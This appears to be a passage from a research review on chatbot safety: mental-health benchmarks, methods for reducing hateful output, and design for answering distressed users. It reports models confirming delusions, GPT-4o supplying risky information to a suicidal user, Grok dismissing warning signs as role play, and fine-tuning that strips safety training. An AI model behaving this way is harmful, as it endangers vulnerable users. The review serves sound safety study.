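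No model answered appropriately more than 80% of the time overall, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models handled mania well but did badly with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 gave appropriate answers only about 45% of the time. Five commercial therapy bots responded appropriately to about half of the ten messages. One of them, Noni, told the person who believed they were dead that they seemed to have "difficult feelings after passing away".

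Noni's reply is gentle and attentive, but wrong. GPT-4o failed in a similar way when a message mentioned losing a job and asked for information that could be dangerous to a suicidal person. In one version of the test, it expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a professional, and then gave the information. Two messages per problem are too few for precise percentages, but a tester who checked only for sympathetic wording would have missed both failures.

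### What newer tests find

Moore and colleagues tested models current in April 2025. A year later, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the stigma questions with eight mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added four conditions, such as bipolar disorder. They asked each model to write out its reasoning and found considerably more stigma there than in the final answers. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that it might reject someone with a lasting illness. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy with human therapists, and they counted even statements that experts would rate as mildly stigmatising. Users who never see the reasoning may not be hurt by it, but it could still influence the advice they get.

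The newest models from the large companies are much less likely to confirm a user's delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose distress rose over 16 turns, and ran each conversation with and without a delusional belief. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. The rate was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. In the conversations without a delusional belief, the rate stayed below 6% for every model.

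The weaker models detected distress about equally well in both versions of each pair, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the user expressed that distress as part of a delusion. They had treated the delusion as true, and on that assumption the situation did not look like an emergency.

Some of the researchers behind the 2025 stigma study later worked on *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses real chat transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots. Newer models received a conversation up to a given user message and wrote the next reply. Another model judged whether that reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

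| Replies | Delusion-related behaviour | Discouraged harm when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

The first row exaggerates the progress because the researchers picked these conversations for the chatbot's bad behaviour. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. The rate therefore fell from about 50% with GPT-4o to 16% with GPT-5.4, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had meanwhile changed its models to help users in distress, which may partly explain the drop. Qwen's figures show that a model can avoid reinforcing a delusion and still say almost nothing to discourage harm, so one measure isn't enough.

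Longer conversations made some of this worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context. A test with a short history would have understated the problem. The judge was right only about 78% of the time, and 18 people can't represent all users. However, leaving out any one of them didn't reverse the main comparisons between models.

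These tests include no model newer than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. They are also about delusions and suicidal thoughts rather than grief, so a model that has stopped endorsing delusions may still offer a grieving son the same condolence six times.

### Why readers often prefer the chatbot's reply

A good deal of evidence, however, suggests that automated replies can compare well with those of professionals. Aquilina and colleagues cite a well-known 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which health professionals read answers to questions posted online by patients they did not know, and rated a chatbot's answers as more empathetic than physicians'. Moore and colleagues' 2025 paper reviews other research in which members of the public could not reliably tell GPT-4's answers about couples' problems from those of therapists.

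Both sets of findings can be right, partly because most of these ratings concern single replies. A man might tell a chatbot that his brother has died in an accident, and that he had refused to lend his brother money the week before. The chatbot answers that it is deeply sorry, that guilt is a natural part of grief, and that he should be gentle with himself. An onlooker who sees only this reply would reasonably prefer it to a doctor's two hurried lines. But the man may have received much the same reply five times that evening, and he can see that none of them mentioned the money.

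Hong and colleagues tested whether an automatic measure of empathy in single replies matched people's experience of a chatbot. They applied it to the conversations of 29 participants, 20 of whom had described the chatbot's empathy as hollow or excessive. The scores did not distinguish these 20 from the nine who were content. Groups this small could hide a moderate difference, but the scores were not a good guide to how participants had felt.

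Onlookers also disagree with one another about how empathetic a reply is. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, trained raters' agreement on four aspects of empathy ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest on whether a reply dismissed the user's emotions. They agreed more on whether a reply was safe, with scores from 0.77 to 0.88. An average rating can hide that some readers found a reply cold.

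Recipients may also care whether a reply comes from a person or a machine. Deng and colleagues cite research in which sympathetic replies from a health chatbot seemed warmer but less sincere, and Amelung and colleagues mention people who find a machine's show of emotion offensive. Raters who don't know which reply came from a machine can't react this way.

Chatbots are also compared with different groups of people. A chatbot may well sound kinder than a busy doctor answering strangers online or a call-centre agent following a sales script. But the therapists in the 2025 experiment had to recognise dangerous messages and respond safely, and the models did worse than they did. Noni's answer to the person who believed they were dead failed at that task, but it might have scored fairly well for empathy.

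Some of the people who receive these replies like them, as onlookers do. In an American survey that Moore and colleagues cite, almost half of the language model users with a diagnosed mental health condition had turned to a model for support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect, offensive or similar statements. The survey may have missed people who stopped using a chatbot because it hurt them early on. To find out how much that matters, researchers would have to assign distressed people to long conversations with either a chatbot or an attentive human, then ask both the participants and outside readers to rate the same replies.

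## Which measures reduce hateful and harassing output, and what do they cost?

Developers can act against hateful and harassing output when choosing the training text, when training the model as an assistant, while the model generates text, after it has produced a draft, and once the product is running. Most of these measures rely on recognising abusive language, so they do little against insensitive replies. They also make mistakes, many of which affect the groups that hate speech targets.

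### Filtering the training text

The most obvious measure is to remove abusive text before pretraining. The text a model is trained on affects how toxic its output is. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell by about half. In *DATE-LM* (2025), including a small proportion of unsafe examples in the training data raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers from 32.0% to 40.7% on one set of toxic chat prompts.

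According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers filter pretraining data with simple rules that drop particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, describes removing sexually explicit material and personal data but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

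Stricter filtering of training data can reduce toxic output but make a model worse at recognising toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.7 from the Pile, a large public text collection. This eliminated 9.2% of the text. Toxic generation after non-toxic prompts fell modestly, from 44.4% to 39.9%, and the model became about 1% worse at recognising toxic text. That decline was small in this case, but it matters because developers increasingly use language models as filters.

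Filters also remove harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares filtering strategies and finds that rule-based and classifier-based filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. A model trained on the filtered data is therefore trained on less text about women, including ordinary writing.

Even perfect filtering of training data would probably not prevent all harmful output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) covers image generators, which may behave differently from language models. The generators still produced unsafe images when their training data contained no known unsafe pictures, at rates from 9.6% to 23.1% depending on the filter and the source of the pictures. They apparently combined elements that were harmless separately, much as a language model can combine a remark about pests with a remark about people. Filtering had almost no effect on image quality,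 but later fine-tuning undid part of the benefit, even when all the fine-tuning pictures were safe.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should judge training text by how the finished chatbot behaves, after all corrections. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who disputed the persona account of emergent misalignment.) Their idea concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. A model often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so directions overlap:

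entanglement of a concept = largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's direction

Overlap here is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, sports rivalry, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's writing about football. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled with others as they added more examples of it. They predicted that a model trained on more abusive text would represent abuse more separately from other concepts, making it easier to remove.

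To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of clean web text for every version and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the version with the most 4chan data than in the clean one.

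They mainly tried to correct the model by steering, which shifts its activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. They also tried DPO, a form of preference training. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, which covers 13 demographic groups. The last column gives the average penalty for failing to predict ordinary web text, so a higher figure means a less capable model.

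| Training text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
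| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic in every comparison where both received the same correction. Under steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan data and shrank above that level. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded against the 4chan model, compared with 46% against the clean model.

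The weak-steering and DPO results are the impressive ones. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen, but with a penalty of 3.23 instead of 2.60, the model gave the correct next word only about half as much probability as before, on average. The models were very small by current standards, the toxic text came from one forum, and the versions with 4chan data had read more text in total. Li and colleagues say the right proportion of toxic text for a real model has to be found by experiment.

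The result also depends on the steering staying on. A company that runs its own model can ensure this, but if it releases the model for download, a user could switch the steering off and get the more toxic version.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) helps explain why filtering works better against some dangers than others. It reports that removing text related to biological weapons gave models durable protection, even against deliberate tampering, but notes that filtering toxic text had sometimes left models less able to resist certain attacks after safety training. One likely reason is that a dangerous procedure depends on specific facts that a model can't easily invent, while an insult requires only ordinary English.

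Rewriting abusive text is a compromise between deleting it and leaving it as it is. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web texts that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and briefly explains why. The model still learns what abuse looks like, but in a format that associates the assistant with refusing it. This seems more promising than either deleting the text or leaving it unchanged, because Vetter and colleagues found that question-and-answer examples influenced assistants more than raw web text did.

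### Preference training and written principles

Preference training is the part of post-training that uses comparisons between replies. In its standard form it works like this:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A person, or another model, chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, so that it gives preferred replies higher scores.
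4. They train the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually learns from this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user asks for insults about a neighbour's religion. Reply A contains a refusal and an offer to help with a noise complaint, and reply B contains the insults. If A scores 3 and B scores 0, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 95% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, by making the chosen reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

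Raters disagree about which reply is better, so developers write principles for them. A principle might allow a reply to explain a hateful ideology but not to argue for it. A language model can apply the principles to far more replies than people could read. Beam's developer trained one copy of its pretrained model for general ability and another, as a safety specialist, on examples aimed at the principles it wanted Beam to follow. It then trained the final model to imitate both. Staff can debate and revise written principles, but nobody can write a rule for every case.

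OpenAI's newer models fail its hate and harassment test far less often than GPT-5.1 did, which suggests that post-training can greatly reduce such output. The scores don't show how much preference training contributed, because the models differed in many other ways.

The effects can also wear off. Li and colleagues cite work in which preference training only bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text, and other work in which harmless-looking fine-tuning removed much of a model's safety training. A business that fine-tunes a bought model therefore needs to test it again. (A short course of good examples can reverse much of emergent misalignment, though perhaps not all of it.)

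Preference training can teach a model the raters' prejudices along with their judgement. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and mainstream white English. The models' choices matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and the models frequently gave those texts lower scores. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to avoid the dialect. Consistent with this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six open models favoured standard English continuations even when the passage was in African American English, especially after constructions like "ain't nobody". Possible causes include biased reward models and web text dominated by standard English.

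### DExperts: steering word by word

Before chatbots had much post-training, researchers looked for ways to correct a model while it was writing. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models. The base model writes the text, a second has learned from non-toxic comments, and a third has learned from toxic ones. Each gives every possible next word a score, which a standard formula converts into a probability. DExperts changes the base model's score:

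new score = base score + α × (non-toxic model's score − toxic model's score)

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Liu and colleagues used 2. Their example is the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". With invented scores, and only two possible next words, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Base | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
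|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 2.0) = 0.0 | 62% | 8% |
| his | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 + 2 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 2.5 | 38% | 92% |

"Her" leads towards an assault, while "his" might lead to something harmless, such as his coat. A list of banned words would miss this difference because neither word is offensive.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The share of prompts that led GPT-2 to write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The text became somewhat less predictable to a larger model, a rough sign of lower fluency, but human judges found it as fluent as before. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful toxic model, and small helper models worked as well as large ones. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3, although the team could see only the 100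 most likely next words.

DExperts is mostly of historical interest as a measure for today's products. It requires running two extra models for every word, and it corrects a tendency that post-training now addresses directly. In the example, it also suppresses "her" because the word often appears near abuse. Across millions of sentences, such corrections can reduce innocent mentions of the people whom abusers target.

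### Input and output filters

A filter can check the user's message before the model reads it, the model's draft before the user sees it, or both. An input filter avoids generating a reply to an obvious request for abuse. It would not have stopped Gemini's message to the Michigan student, which followed an ordinary question. An output filter could have stopped it if it checked the text before any of it appeared on the screen. Output filters need the user's question as well as the reply, because "Yes, all of them" can be harmless or vile depending on what the user asked.

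Traditional filters learn from human-labelled examples. In *Tending to the Digital Commons*, Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025) explain that such a filter must first decide whether a text is hateful, merely offensive or acceptable, and may then have to identify the target and the kind of attack. Sarcasm, coded language and local slang make both steps difficult. Newer filters are often language models that read a written policy along with the text. Chance and Chang (2026) describe several in *Policy Over Purpose*. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, is asked whether a text breaks the policy and calculates the probability that the answer is "Yes". Meta's LlamaGuard 3 chooses among 14 hazard categories, including hate.

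#### Choosing a threshold

Someone must decide how high a score has to be before the system blocks a text. The usual method is to run the filter on labelled examples, count both kinds of error at each possible threshold, and choose the balance that does least harm. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold follows from the two costs:

threshold = cost of blocking a harmless text / (cost of blocking a harmless text + cost of missing a hateful one)

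If missing a hateful reply is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block any reply whose probability of being hateful is above 1/20, or 0.05. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. A bot that posts in public therefore needs a lower threshold than a private writing assistant, because a hateful reply does more harm in public. But real filter scores are often inaccurate as probabilities, so operators still have to check them against examples from their own service.

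Suppose a service sends 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are hateful. Its filter catches 95% of the hateful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 hateful replies and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones (1% of 999,000). Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked replies are hateful, because hateful replies are so rare that even a 1% error rate on the rest blocks far more harmless replies than hateful ones.

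The operator could raise the threshold or send flagged replies to a slower, more careful checker. The figures for both alternatives are invented too:

| | Hateful replies stopped | Hateful replies delivered | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 |
| Original filter, then a second check (confirms 95% of hateful flags and 10% of harmless ones) | about 902 | about 98 | 999 |

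The second check does better here only if the two checkers make different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second will confirm most of the first one's errors.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the system does next. If it writes another draft without telling the user, most of the 9,990 users get a normal reply a moment later. If it scolds the user or closes the conversation, as the Virgin Money bot threatened to do, thousands of people who did nothing wrong are scolded or cut off.

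### Who bears the errors?

An average false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of users. A rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine tenths of users and 5.5% for the remaining tenth.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed how large such gaps could be. They trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect. One classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave a friendly African American English equivalent containing the word "ass" a score of 95%.

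The 46.3% doesn't apply to everyday conversation, because those tweets came from a search for terms linked to hate speech. On a more general collection, the same classifier marked African American English as offensive about twice as often as white-aligned English. But Sap and colleagues counted a false positive only where the original labellers had found a tweet inoffensive, so the count missed tweets that the labellers themselves had wrongly marked as offensive. In a further experiment, workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some workers were first reminded to consider the dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether African American English tweets could offend anyone was 0.55 without the reminder and 0.44 with it. The reminder was easy to add, but three quarters of the workers were white, so it may have made them more cautious without improving their judgement.

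Such labels also affect what a model can write. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next in a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English when the correction was off, and almost 400 times as high when it was set to high strength.

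When a prompt was in African American English, human judges found that the corrected models' responses were more often off topic and less fluent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled examples, in which the dialect and the names of minorities appear too often alongside the label "toxic". The more strongly developers suppressed toxicity, the more they also suppressed the dialect and these names. Microsoft's Zo, a chatbot released after Tay, could talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

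### Do newer filters make the same mistakes?

Many commercial moderation filters block harmless text and also miss hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The filters often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too much counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful speech) and too much harmless writing about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. All of them also missed hate expressed through hints and stereotypes. OpenAI's and Amazon's filters did slightly better than the others.

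Filters also still treat English dialects unequally. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 image requests into five English dialects and ran them through three text filters. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It wrongly flagged fewer requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, so unfamiliar grammar doesn't always raise a score.

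OpenAI's filter, by contrast, rarely flagged harmless requests in standard English (0.2%), but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones, and about three percentage points fewer in African American English. One product might thus unfairly block a speaker of that dialect, and another might protect them less. Random typing errors of similar size did not explain the differences, so the filters were reacting to the dialects themselves. However, machine translation can exaggerate a dialect, and the filters might handle real users' writing better.

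Reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves, are harder still. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Each person judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They often disagreed, and agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hiring annotators from the community that reclaimed a slur is sensible, but it won't produce a single correct answer.

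Chance and Chang gave the same posts to eight language models, four of them built for moderation. Agreement with the majority of the annotators ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a filter designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed improved its results, but mainly by lowering its scores for everything, including real abuse. The annotators disagreed so much that no model could have matched them closely, but their disagreement doesn't justify flagging every reclaimed use.

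Chatbot operators can partly solve this problem in a way that social media platforms cannot, by using different rules for input and output. Since a chatbot should avoid reclaimed slurs anyway, a strict output filter blocks little acceptable text apart from quotations and discussions of the words themselves. An equally strict input filter would block messages from users who are describing their own lives or reporting abuse.

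The errors are harder to see in languages other than English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, using pairs of hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between languages. A system that rarely flags anything in a language will also have few false positives there, so it can look fair even though it doesn't protect users. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, but the test sentences are public and others can check them.

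Balancing the training data can remove some of the bias. Kim and colleagues retrained one filter with equal numbers of examples from standard English and the five dialects, and the gap between them disappeared. Most of the benefit came from showing the filter the dialects more often, not from a more elaborate training method. The expense is in collecting real examples, which are scarce for many dialects.

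### Warning people before they send a message

A filter can also warn writers and let them decide whether to send a message. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports on four workshops about an imaginary phone keyboard that would flag toxic messages before people sent them. The 18 participants were researchers, experts on online abuse, volunteer moderators, and people who had sent toxic messages and regretted it.

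Participants expected a warning to help people who were angry or hadn't realised how a phrase would sound. A Twitter trial that Warner and colleagues cite supports this. After a warning, users deleted 9% of the offensive posts and revised 22%. But participants thought determined abusers would switch to voice notes or enjoy the attention. One moderator imagined a contest: "Who can be the most hateful with a percentage score?" Others pointed out the keyboard would wrongly flag affectionate insults between friends, and would miss a campaign in which hundreds of people each send one mild message.

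Eighteen people discussing an imaginary product can identify risks but not measure them. Their advice still applies to any chatbot that drafts messages for users. Such a chatbot could warn that a draft may come across as threatening without showing a score, since an abuser could also use the score to see how close the text is to the limit. The report later discusses how the chatbot should answer someone who is abusive.

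### Release and operation

A model and its filters can pass every test and then fail because of a line in the system prompt, as seems to have happened with Grok. Developers should therefore test the complete system users will see, before and after every change to the instructions, the search tools or the code that assembles the context, and compare the results. The test set should contain ordinary conversations, hostile ones and harmless ones about sensitive subjects, in several dialects.

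The number of tests limits what a result with no failures can prove. If n independent replies contain no failure, the true failure rate for that kind of conversation is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 replies without a failure. A machine can generate and grade that many quickly, but its mistakes then limit the result's accuracy.

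A staged rollout gives the new version to a small share of users first. It limits the damage from whatever the tests missed:

hateful replies delivered = failure rate × replies per hour × share of users × hours until shutdown

Suppose a faulty update makes one reply in 5,000 hateful on a service that sends two million replies an hour. The service delivers 6,400 hateful replies if every user receives the update and staff take 16 hours to stop it, but only four if 1% of users receive it and staff stop it after an hour. A small trial may not include any hostile users, however, because they tend to arrive once a failure becomes famous. For a bot that posts publicly, the operator should have its own testers act as hostile users.

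Limiting a bot's live inputs reduces what strangers can do to it. An operator can stop the bot from reading user profiles, exclude posts from new or suspicious accounts, mark retrieved text as material to discuss and not as instructions, and keep raw conversations out of later training. Each of these measures would have closed a route that users exploited, or may have exploited, with Tay or Grok. However, they also leave the bot with less information about current news, and it sometimes can't explain the post a user asks about.

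User reports reveal failures that no tester thought of, including messages that were hurtful only because of the user's situation. People outside the conversation should also be able to file reports, since the target of a fake image may have no account. But some reports are false. Warner and colleagues mention activists who used Instagram's reporting tool to get porn performers' accounts closed, and political groups that did the same to rivals on Facebook. If a company trains its filter directly on reports, an organised group could make it block a minority's ordinary speech. Staff should therefore review reports before the company acts on them.

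Finally, someone on duty needs the authority and means to switch the bot off, or at least stop it posting, before the cause is known. A sudden rise in filter flags or user reports can trigger an automatic pause, but a false alarm then interrupts the service for everyone. That matters little for a bot that jokes on social media, but much more for a companion that lonely people talk to every night. Restoring the previous version is often better than shutting down completely, if staff have kept it ready.

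Nobody seems to have tested these operating measures in controlled experiments. The case for them is based on arithmetic and on failures they might have prevented or shortened. But researchers have directly measured the effects of filtering and training, though often on small or old models.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Learning abuse in pretraining | Less toxic output from small models; mixed results after safety training | Loses innocent text; model may recognise abuse less well |
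| Keeping some toxic text, then correcting | Toxicity that is hard to remove later | Consistent gains, but only in one-billion-parameter models | More toxic model if someone removes the correction |
| Preference training and written principles | Agreeing to hateful requests | Large falls in developers' own tests, with other changes mixed in | Raters' biases; needless refusals; later fine-tuning can undo it |
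| DExperts | Toxic continuations of harmless prompts | Large reduction in GPT-2 and an early GPT-3 | Two extra models; may suppress harmless words |
| Input and output filters | Failures that remain after training | Useful but uneven across groups, dialects and languages | False positives; delay |
| Warnings before sending | Impulsive abuse by users | About three in ten flagged posts deleted or revised in a Twitter trial | Little effect on determined abusers, who may make a game of it |
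| Tests after every change | Faulty instructions or code | The Grok failure; no controlled comparison | Slower updates |
| Staged rollout | Failures that tests missed | Simple arithmetic | Slower release; may miss hostile users |
| Limits on live inputs | Hostile posts and planted instructions | Tay and Grok | Less current and less informed replies |
| User reports | Unforeseen harms | Workshops and known cases of misuse | Staff time; false reports |
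| Quick shutdown | A failure already under way | Tay and Grok each ran for about 16 hours | Interrupts the service for everyone |

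## How can a system be designed to answer distress well?

To answer a distressed user well, a system has to detect the distress, take account of earlier messages, choose a suitable reply, offer help, and sometimes hand the user over to a person. It can fail at any of these steps. Filters for abusive language aren't enough, because they won't stop a system from sending a widow a cheerful sales offer. OpenAI has published a lot about its own attempts, so much of the evidence concerns ChatGPT. Most of the evidence is about suicide, delusions and emotional dependence, and far less is about grief.

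### Noticing distress

Some systems use a separate classifier to check each message for distress, while others leave the judgement to the language model. Either approach can miss someone who writes indirectly, such as a man who wants a good home for his dog "for afterwards", or mistake "this deadline is killing me" for a crisis.

False alarms are hard to avoid because few of the messages a chatbot receives show serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter detector would miss too many people. That is reasonable if a flag only makes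 the model ask whether the user is all right, but sending the police to someone's home requires much stronger evidence.

A system can also detect alarming words but find a harmless explanation for them. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in The Observer, describes tests in which Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, simulated a vulnerable user with growing delusions. Grok 4.1 often classed disturbing messages as role play and never checked whether the user was really playing, which it could have done with one question.

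Chatbots also detect some conditions better than others. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where possible. It credited the companies with progress on suicide prevention but found that the chatbots missed warning signs of anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

### Using earlier messages

A woman's request for help with her will is ordinary on its own, but it's worrying if she wrote an hour earlier that her family would be better off without her. Within one conversation, the earlier message is usually still in the model's context, but a message from last week's conversation usually isn't.

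OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes changes for both cases. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation. For signs spread over several conversations, a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT sees only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they don't serve as general memory. It reported these improvements in safe replies on difficult internal tests:

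| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI didn't give. If the model originally answered safely in 40 out of 100 conversations, a 50% improvement could mean 60 safe answers (50% more than 40) or 90 (50 percentage points more). The tests also used simulated high-risk situations, so they don't show how many real users received a better reply.

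The notes can also cause problems. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some apparently contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as suicidal because of what a character said. Even an accurate note can become outdated, and a woman who has recovered may resent a worried reply to a question about her will. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats. This suggests that the notes don't make replies worse for ordinary users, but it is little evidence of how they affect someone who has recovered.

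More context helps some models but not others. In Nicholls's tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro confirmed the user's delusions. In DelusionEval, the study of real transcripts, a long conversation history made models less likely to discourage self-harm. Developers therefore have to test each new model with both short and long histories.

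### Choosing a reply

A good reply to the man who had refused his brother a loan would mention the loan, answer any question he had asked, and avoid repeating a condolence he had already received. These qualities are hard to reward in training unless someone writes them down, because a grader with no instructions may prefer the most sympathetic wording.

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe signs of distress and the desirable and undesirable ways to answer. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT's default model to follow the guides. It also routed sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

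According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers suggested the reminders after a study of heavy users, but some people at OpenAI considered the study too small, and nothing happened for months. Routing could also have a drawback if the second model has a different manner and the user feels that a friend has suddenly turned into an official.

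OpenAI published an example of the new behaviour, in which a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear without ridicule, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests a breathing exercise and people to talk to, and asks what feels most frightening. But it runs to more than 300 words, with headings and several lists, which is a lot to read while panicking. ChatGPT's messages to teenagers have since become about half as long, a change that Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) welcomes because short messages are easier to take in during a crisis.

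### Offering help without closing the conversation

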